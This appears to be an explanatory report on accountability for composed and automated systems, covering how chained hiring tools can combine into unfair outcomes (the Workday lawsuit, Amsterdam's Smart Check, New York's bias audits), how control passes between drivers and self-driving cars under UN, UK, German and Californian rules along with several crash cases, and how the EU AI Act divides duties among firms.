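Repeated chances at the same thing can also widen the gap between two people's odds. Suppose every college admits one student with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2. The distance between the students is 0.1, so each college is fair. If both apply to three colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one place are about 66 and 49 percent, a gap of 17 points when their distance allows only 10. With twenty colleges the gap almost disappears, because both students will nearly always get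 in somewhere.

The order of decisions matters too. A company that interviews people until it has filled its vacancies may assess each candidate fairly and still favour friends of its employees, who hear about the jobs first and are interviewed first. Shuffling the full list of candidates before assessing anyone fixes this. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no procedure is fair if the company does not know how many people will apply and the candidates could come in the worst possible order.

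These proofs show that fair components can form an unfair system, but they do not measure how often this happens in real hiring systems. Testing one component therefore cannot establish whether the whole system is fair. Somebody also has to decide which outcome matters, such as an interview, an offer or a job at any employer.

The same reasoning applies when the components are AI agents. One agent might summarise CVs while a second scores the summaries. If the first leaves out the reasons for career gaps, the second can score all the summaries consistently and still disadvantage parents. Testing only the second agent would miss this because it never receives the omitted reasons.

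### One model, many employers

Several employers can also use the same system. Suppose five employers each reject 30 percent of applicants, and everybody applies to all five. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If they all use one system that gives each person the same answer every time, all five reject the same 30 percent. Out of 10,000 applicants, 3,000 would then get no interview, instead of about 24.

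An auditor who checked the five employers separately would notice no difference, because each still rejects 3,000 people. The auditor would have to track applicants across employers to see that all five reject the same people.

Even without a shared system, real employers' decisions aren't fully independent, because most employers turn down people who lack the right qualifications. Real employers also don't all use the same system. If each employer rejects 30 percent of applicants, and three of the five use the shared system while the other two decide independently, all five reject 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, of applicants. That is still about eleven times as many as with five independent employers.

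A shared hiring system is easier to correct than several biased recruiters, because one correction reaches every employer at once. But a person whom the system misjudges can be rejected by every employer that uses it. When employers decide independently, an applicant rejected because of one recruiter's odd dislike of career changers can still be hired elsewhere.

Copies of one model can create the same problem inside a single company. Suppose an employer has three AI agents assess each applicant and follows the majority, and each agent wrongly rejects 10 percent of good candidates. If their mistakes are independent, the majority wrongly rejects only 2.8 percent. If the agents make identical mistakes because they run on the same model, the figure is still 10 percent, even though the employer has three matching assessments on file for each applicant.

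### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California is testing whether Workday, which supplies widely used software for recruiting and managing staff, can be liable for discrimination in hiring. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He also alleges that he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., and that another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

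In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday answered that it only supplied software, while the federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for its customers. But she let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

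Lin began with the statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Earlier courts had held that a company becomes an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional function like hiring to it. That test depends on which function the employer delegates, not on how the agent performs it, so Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs in an office. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward.

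Lin also explained why most software companies would not count as agents of the employers who use their products. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program took no part in choosing whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about an imaginary vendor that deliberately used its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and didn't tell its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would appear to be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent. The party at fault is easy to identify, so this responsibility gap comes from the way the law assigns duties.

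Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The remaining claim was disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday objected that its tools vary by customer. Lin replied that rejections from over 100 jobs in many industries made a shared cause plausible, and that Workday was the "common denominator".

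That was enough to start a lawsuit, but it is far from proving discrimination. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received over 27 million offers. If every application had the same chance of success, the odds of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. But chances differ widely between people and jobs, and among so many applicants some will be rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination.

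In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that using one AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was a single policy, and that common evidence could show whether it disadvantaged older people, even if some employers gave the system's results more weight than others did.

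In June 2026, Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's own anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not a customer is also liable. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

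Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people, and that each customer decides which features to switch on. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that did not use a disputed feature as from 112 that did.

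The last argument would be strong if the rejection rates were the same, because a feature that is switched off cannot reject anybody. But the rates cannbe worked out from a list of disappointing outcomes. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate the ratio that an age claim would normally depend on.

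Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday told Fortune (2025) that the tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, they could still discriminate, because a CV that lists Morehouse College and a 1995 graduation gives strong clues to the applicant's race and age.

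Employers remain responsible too. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Mobley case began years after employers had started using the software, whereas Amsterdam tried to find the bias in a welfare model before relying on it. In 2021, the year the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, the city began an experiment to show that AI could detect welfare fraud ethically. Its model, Smart Check, picked out social assistance applications that seemed to need further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, the city had trained it on historical data, and an employee checked its results.

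The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each factor so that people can see why an application scored highly. The city also left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, but tests still showed bias against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. If officials had investigated migrants too readily, for example, a developer could give those investigations less weight.

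The revised model then processed real applications in a live pilot and was still biased, but now against women and Dutch nationals. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*, whose project the Rainforest Journalism Fund presents, obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. They report that the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

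Reweighting balances a model on the cases its developers already have. New applicants may differ from those cases, and a change that helps one group can shift the extra scrutiny to another. Either could explain what happened in Amsterdam, but one pilot is not enough to tell which did. The pilot does show that a model corrected on past cases can still treat new applicants unfairly.

Smart Check was also one step in a longer process. Officials had previously decided whom to investigate, their decisions became training data, and an employee would act on the model's selections. In its register entry, the city had listed equal treatment among the pilot's expected advantages, based on its own bias analysis, and promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Amsterdam kept that promise and dropped Smart Check, which is much easier to do before a system has replaced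 the staff who did the work.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, was one of the first laws anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithms, as Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* notes. Private employers that use automated tools in hiring must commission an audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

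The auditor calculates the ratios used in the four-fifths rule for each sex, race and ethnicity category and for combinations of them. The law does not require a tool to reach 0.80, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so one that met every requirement would have missed two of the three kinds of discrimination Mobley first alleged.

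The law also applies to tools one at a time. In the earlier example, the published results would show a respectable 0.85 for both the CV screener and the interview scorer, but would not include the combined 0.72. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to three programs may not have to audit any of them.

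Many employers appear to have published nothing. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports on a study that found little disclosure, and adds that nobody verifies the accuracy of what is disclosed. An outsider cannot easily tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or does not use a tool the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city had received only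 two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to its helpline, staff routed three correctly.

Employers are supposed to tell applicants when software screens their applications, and applicants who do not know about the screening have no reason to complain about it. Two complaints in a city of over eight million people therefore do not show that applicants were satisfied. According to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed no AI use or posted no audit.

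The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more checks on its own initiative. Those changes would address the weak enforcement but would not require anyone to test several tools together.

### Who should test the whole chain

The employer is best placed to test its hiring process from the first application to the final offer, because it knows who applied and whom it chose, and it decides which tools to combine and in what order. The test should include the recruiters, since their choices can widen or narrow a gap that the software leaves. To run the test, the employer needs each vendor to give it a record of what the tool did with every applicant, and it should insist on that before signing the contract.

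Small employers will have too few applicants for a reliable result. If 10 of 40 people from one group pass and 8 of 40 from another, the ratio of their pass rates is exactly 0.80, and one more rejection in the second group lowers it to 0.70. A vendor can get a steadier figure by combining results from hundreds of customers. Only the vendor is likely to notice that its tool rejects the same people at one employer after another. Vendors should therefore have to test for both repeated rejection and differences between groups.

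Workday argues that customers configure the tools themselves. That is a fair objection to holding the vendor responsible for everything, but a weaker one to making it keep count, because Workday could tell the court how many of the employers in the dispute had switched a feature on. The European Union's AI Act also divides duties between providers and deployers, though this can leave each side assuming that the other has tested the combination.

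Both sides have a reason not to test for gaps. A company that measures a gap creates evidence that a plaintiff can use, while one that never collects applicants' ages can say, as Workday does, that the data shows nothing about age. Companies with the largest gaps are therefore likely to be the least willing to test voluntarily. A regulator could require the test, let an independent body hold the sensitive data, and treat a company that finds and repairs a gap more leniently than one that avoided testing.

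The duty to test should also apply again whenever somebody changes the chain. An employer that adds an interview scorer to an existing CV screener should have to measure the final result again before relying on the two together, even if neither program has changed. In the two-stage example, a trial run would have shown the ratio of 0.72 before the employer had rejected anyone.

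## How should control pass between a driver and a self-driving car?

A driver who takes back control of a car at motorway speed has only a few seconds and one attempt, whereas an employer that finds a gap between two stages of a hiring process can correct it and run the process again. Lawmakers have specified the handoff between car and driver more closely than almost any other. UN rules set out what the car must do while it waits for the driver to respond, and a British statute determines whom prosecutors can charge if something goes wrong.

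### Who is driving at each level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, classes driver control assistance systems as level 2 because they can perform only parts of the driving task. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. At level 4, the car must be able to reach a safe stop without help, so it can run with nobody in the driver's seat.

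Level 3 is the awkward one, because its safety partly depends on a person who has permission to stop paying attention.

### A transition demand, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the text in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

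A transition demand is the car's request that the driver take over. The car must issue one when it approaches a planned end to automated driving, such as a motorway exit, when it meets something unplanned, such as roadworks or bad weather, and when it detects a fault. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The car checks that the driver is still available by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. A driver can therefore watch a film on the car's screen but cannot sleep.

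The demand then runs as follows:

1. At the start, the car shows a visual warning and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It turns off any film or game on its own screens and carries on driving.
2. After four seconds at most, it makes the warning more insistent. Unless the car is standing still, the warning must now include something the driver can feel.
3. The driver normally takes over by holding the steering wheel. The system checks that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors, before it switches off.
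4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights, brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.
5. Once the car has stopped, it stays put until somebody moves it manually, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

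A car travels a long way during a ten-second warning. At speed v, it covers 10v before braking and v²/2a while braking at deceleration a. The table assumes that the car holds a constant speed during the warning and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | First 4 seconds | First 10 seconds | Braking | Warning and braking together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 113 km/h (70 mph) | 125 m | 313 m | 122 m | 435 m |
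| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For a planned exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least half a kilometre ahead. An unplanned event may leave less room. If the car detects a blocked lane 300 metres away at that speed, it would get there in just over eight seconds, before the ten seconds were up. The regulation therefore requires the car to keep driving during the warning, stop for the obstacle itself and brake harder if a collision is imminent. After a severe fault, the car can begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

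### How quickly drivers take over

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds while reading. At that speed, a car travels 47 metres in the extra second and a half. The slowest driver took almost 26 seconds, enough time to travel about 800 metres.

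Most of these drivers would have taken control within the ten seconds set by Regulation 157. The slowest would have found the car already braking. That is safer than the system switching off, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it.

Drivers who take back control quickly can still drive poorly. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but handled the situation worse. In a 2014 study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A driver can therefore hold the wheel and look at the road, as the regulation requires, and still be driving badly half a minute later.

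Experiments may also make drivers look faster than they are. Volunteers know that a request to take over is coming and may get several in an hour, whereas a commuter might go for months without one. In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when they had already done so in the same experiment, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet. Regulation 157 lets the car turn off its own screens, but the car can't stop the driver from holding a phone.

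### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases legal responsibility on who or what is controlling the car, and gives three parties different duties.

The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for the car's ability to drive itself safely and legally while the authorisation lasts. It must be of good repute, have enough money, and be named in a public register. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control while the automated feature is driving. Some vehicles will not need a user-in-charge. On their journeys, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

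A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while they read a newspaper, they have committed no offence. But they still count as the driver for other purposes, so they must not be drunk or unlicensed.

The immunity also covers some of what happens just after a takeover. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist, the user-in-charge grabs the wheel and the car hits the cyclist a second later. The user-in-charge remains immune if the collision resulted from what the car had done and they then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. This rule is sensible because people steer badly just after a takeover, but courts will have to decide how well a careful driver could drive after, say, twenty minutes of reading a newspaper.

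The immunity has limits:

- It ends when a transition demand has run its full time, whether or not the person has taken over. But if the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation requires, the person keeps the immunity.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or where the car is parked if the user-in-charge chooses to walk away from it.
- It does not protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not allowed to.

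Anyone claiming the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time had not run out. The evidence will usually be in the car's data. Regulation 157 requires a recorder that shows who was in control, but an ordinary motorist will probably need the company's help to read it. The company may prefer an interpretation that blames the motorist, so easy access to the recording matters almost as much as the immunity.

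If an authorised car kills someone through bad driving, there may be nobody to convict of a driving offence. The authorised self-driving entity instead faces regulatory penalties, which a statement to the UK Parliament lists as compliance notices, redress notices, fines and the loss of an authorisation or licence. Under the Act, responsibility passes with control, but a company that caused a death may face a milder sanction than a person would for the same driving. Losing an authorisation could still hurt the company more than a fine, since it can take every car of that type off the road.

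#### Candour and no-blame investigation

The Act does make it a crime to hide safety problems, a rule often called a duty of candour. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to supply such information when a rule or official notice requires it. Suppose a developer's tests show that its cars often fail to detect people pushing bicycles at night, and it leaves this out of a required report. The omission is an offence even if no one is hurt, with a maximum of five years' imprisonment for an individual. If one of the cars then kills someone it failed to detect in this way, the offence becomes an aggravated one.

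The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions, and it has to disclose only what the rules or an official demand. The strength of the duty will therefore depend on regulations that ministers have not yet written. Those regulations may require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for the information. This is fairer than naming someone to answer for everything the car does, because the nominated person can at least check a report before it goes out.

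The UK Parliament also provided for inspectors who investigate incidents without deciding blame or liability. They can enter premises, seize equipment and demand evidence, even from the police. Their role is modelled on that of air and rail accident investigators, to whom people may speak more openly because the investigators aren't building a case against them. Inspectors can also look into incidents that could have caused harm but didn't, which courts would rarely hear about.

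The government describes its investigation capability as "independent" in its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. But the transport secretary appoints the inspectors, who are civil servants, and also authorises the vehicles. If an inquiry finds that a car should never have been approved, the inspectors will need enough protection to publish that finding.

#### What is in force in late 2026

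Most of this system does not operate yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation. Until a car has been authorised, nobody can be its user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

The government has proposed that automated cars should drive at least as well as a "careful and competent" human, a higher standard than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. But *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on the safety principles, leaves the handing back of control to other rules. The Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take over, but doesn't specify how many seconds. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* has a section on users-in-charge and transition demands.

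One part of the Automated Vehicles Act has started early. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that permits for automated passenger services, which can allow taxi or bus services to run without a driver, became available on 15 May 2026. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government grants the permits, but Transport for London must consent to any service in the capital. The committee wants Transport for London, which already licenses the city's taxis, to have full power over the permits there.

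London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. For now, it uses cars licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles instead of operating under a permit. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this route requires a licensed driver who stays legally responsible throughout, even while the software is driving. The Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving vehicles* (2026) shows one driver holding his hands ready to intervene. A driver who can correct the software in time has some real control, but one who gets half a second's notice is in a moral crumple zone, liable to be blamed for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

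### German and Californian rules

Germany allowed level 3 driving in 2017. The person behind the wheel may turn away from the road but legally remains the driver. They must take over without delay when the car signals them to, and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. If a tyre bursts and the car gives no signal, a German driver may be at fault for not reacting, whereas a British user-in-charge would keep their immunity. The German rule makes use of a person who happens to notice danger, but it leaves drivers unsure how much attention they must keep on the road, since what seems obvious in court may not have been obvious to someone answering an email.

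A 2021 German law requires cars without a driver to have "technical supervision" by a natural person, who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. The vehicle's keeper must provide the supervision, and the manufacturer must show that the vehicle can put itself into a safe state. Investigators can question a named supervisor, but that person can fairly be held responsible only for the requests that reached them.

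California mostly regulates the company. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and public use, and can suspend them. For years, though, police could not ticket a car with nobody in it. When officers in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only contact the company. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, as the party in control of the car, and the manufacturer must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice is not a fine, so its effect depends on whether the DMV acts on a pattern of notices.

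### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but a television programme was playing on her phone and she repeatedly looked down.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it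 determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid false alarms, and the warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 39 mph and was three and a half metres from Herzberg.

Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of drivers. Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

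In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Watching the road was her job, so the case against her was not unfair in itself. But the people who removed the second crew member and turned off the brakes faced no charges, which is hard to defend because they had made those choices calmly and months ahead. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, did not keep its managers' decisions out of the NTSB's public report, and later sold its self-driving unit.

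A no-blame investigation can therefore find the causes that a prosecution leaves out, but nobody has to act on what it finds.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over to the kerb to reduce risk, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath the car. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look before moving the car.

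The next day, Cruise met regulators. According to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video in the meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

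Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road safety regulator. It agreed to pay that regulator a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

The fines were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and California could suspend them without waiting for a conviction. Responsibility fell on Cruise, the party in control, largely because there was no driver in the car to blame. But the regulators depended on Cruise for the video. The candour offences in the British Act cover false reports like this one, and inspectors with power to seize the recording would not have had to rely on the company's internet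 connection.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to find a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

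Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. At level 2, the driver has to supervise throughout, so formally he never handed over responsibility. But as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains, the judge largely rejected Tesla's argument before the trial. A driver can be at fault while a defective design also contributes to the crash, and she left a jury to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective.

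In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, but Tesla owes about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which is a third of the total of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not reduce for McGee's share of the fault.

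Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and points to McGee's 67 percent share of the blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

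This division of fault seems to reflect who had control better than the outcome in Tempe did. McGee chose to look for the phone and press the accelerator, while Tesla chose where Autopilot would work and how strictly it checked that drivers were paying attention. The punitive award is separate because it depends on how badly Tesla behaved, not on how much of the crash it caused. A civil suit can make a manufacturer pay large compensation even when no prosecutor would charge the company, but this one took more than six years, and the victims had to bring it themselves.

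### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still hand some decisions to people. When a robotaxi can't interpret a scene, it can contact a remote assistance worker, who looks at its camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. The software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers the car from a distance, and a connection delay can be fatal.

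In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told a Senate committee that some of its remote workers are in the Philippines. It later disclosed that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. If every car needed a minute and a half of help each hour, the workers could not keep up.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first asked a remote worker to confirm this. The company said so many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A ratio of remote workers to cars that works on an ordinary day can fail in an emergency because all the cars face the same problem at once.

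Remote workers also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's warning signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to a preliminary NTSB report. The worker caused the error in one sense, but Waymo had chosen the question, the images and the time available, and had designed the car to act on a single answer.

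Under the British Act, the licensed operator, which hires the workers and sets their caseload, would be responsible for how the company handled such a request. This will only work if the licence rules require operators to have enough staff for an event like the power cut and to record each question, the answer, the delay and what the car did next. The London Assembly Transport Committee also heard that dealings between driverless cars and emergency services were disjointed, and that there was no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. A taxi driver would notice an assault or illness and could respond, so an operator that removes the driver has to arrange for somebody else to do so.

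## How do laws divide duties among those who build, supply and use a system?

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, one authorised company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Many AI products have no such company, because several firms each supply a part. The EU's AI Act gives each firm duties according to its role, and a firm that modifies the product can take on a different role.

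For example, a Canadian company might build a tool that ranks job applicants. It uses an American company's general-purpose model, the kind that also runs chatbots, and buys in a component that turns CVs into structured data. A Dublin firm imports the tool, and a Spanish supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. Because hiring is on Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the Canadian company is the provider of a high-risk system and the supermarket chain is its deployer. Their high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027.

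### One hiring tool, five companies

| Company | What it must do | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | The model's capabilities and limits, to companies that build on it |
| Supplier of the CV component | Sign a written agreement with the provider | The information and technical access the provider needs to comply |
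| Provider | Manage risks, check training data, design for human oversight, assess the tool, register it, correct faults | Instructions for use, to the employer; incident reports, to the authorities |
| Importer | Check that the provider did the assessment and the paperwork, and refuse the tool if not | Its own name and address, with the tool; warnings of risks, to the provider and authorities |
| Deployer (the supermarket) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, keep logs | Notice to applicants and workers; risks and incidents, to the provider and authorities |

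The provider has the longest list of duties. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces part of it, including the CE mark and a signed declaration that the system conforms to the Act. The provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a supermarket that relies on the CE mark is relying on the Canadian company's assessment of its own product. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor.

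The importer checks only that an assessment exists, not whether it was done well. If the Canadian company sells its tool directly to the supermarket over the internet, there may be no importer, but the company must still appoint a representative in the EU.

The model maker's duties have applied since August 2025, but they are owed to the companies that build on the model and to the regulator. The supermarket learns only what the provider puts in the instructions. If the model maker knows that its model marks down CVs with career gaps, the recruiter who could do something about it will find out only if the model maker tells the provider and the provider includes it in the instructions.

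Article 25 is meant to secure the first transfer. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and each supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of supplied items. Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but makers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. It is hard to see how this will work when a provider downloads a free model and has had no contact with its maker.

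### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another party takes over the provider's duties in three situations. The supermarket would become the provider if it put its own name on the tool and offered it to its franchisees. In that case, a contract between the two companies can divide the work differently. The supermarket would also become the provider if it made a substantial modification, such as retraining the tool on its own staff records. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider that plans for retraining in its assessment can keep the role.

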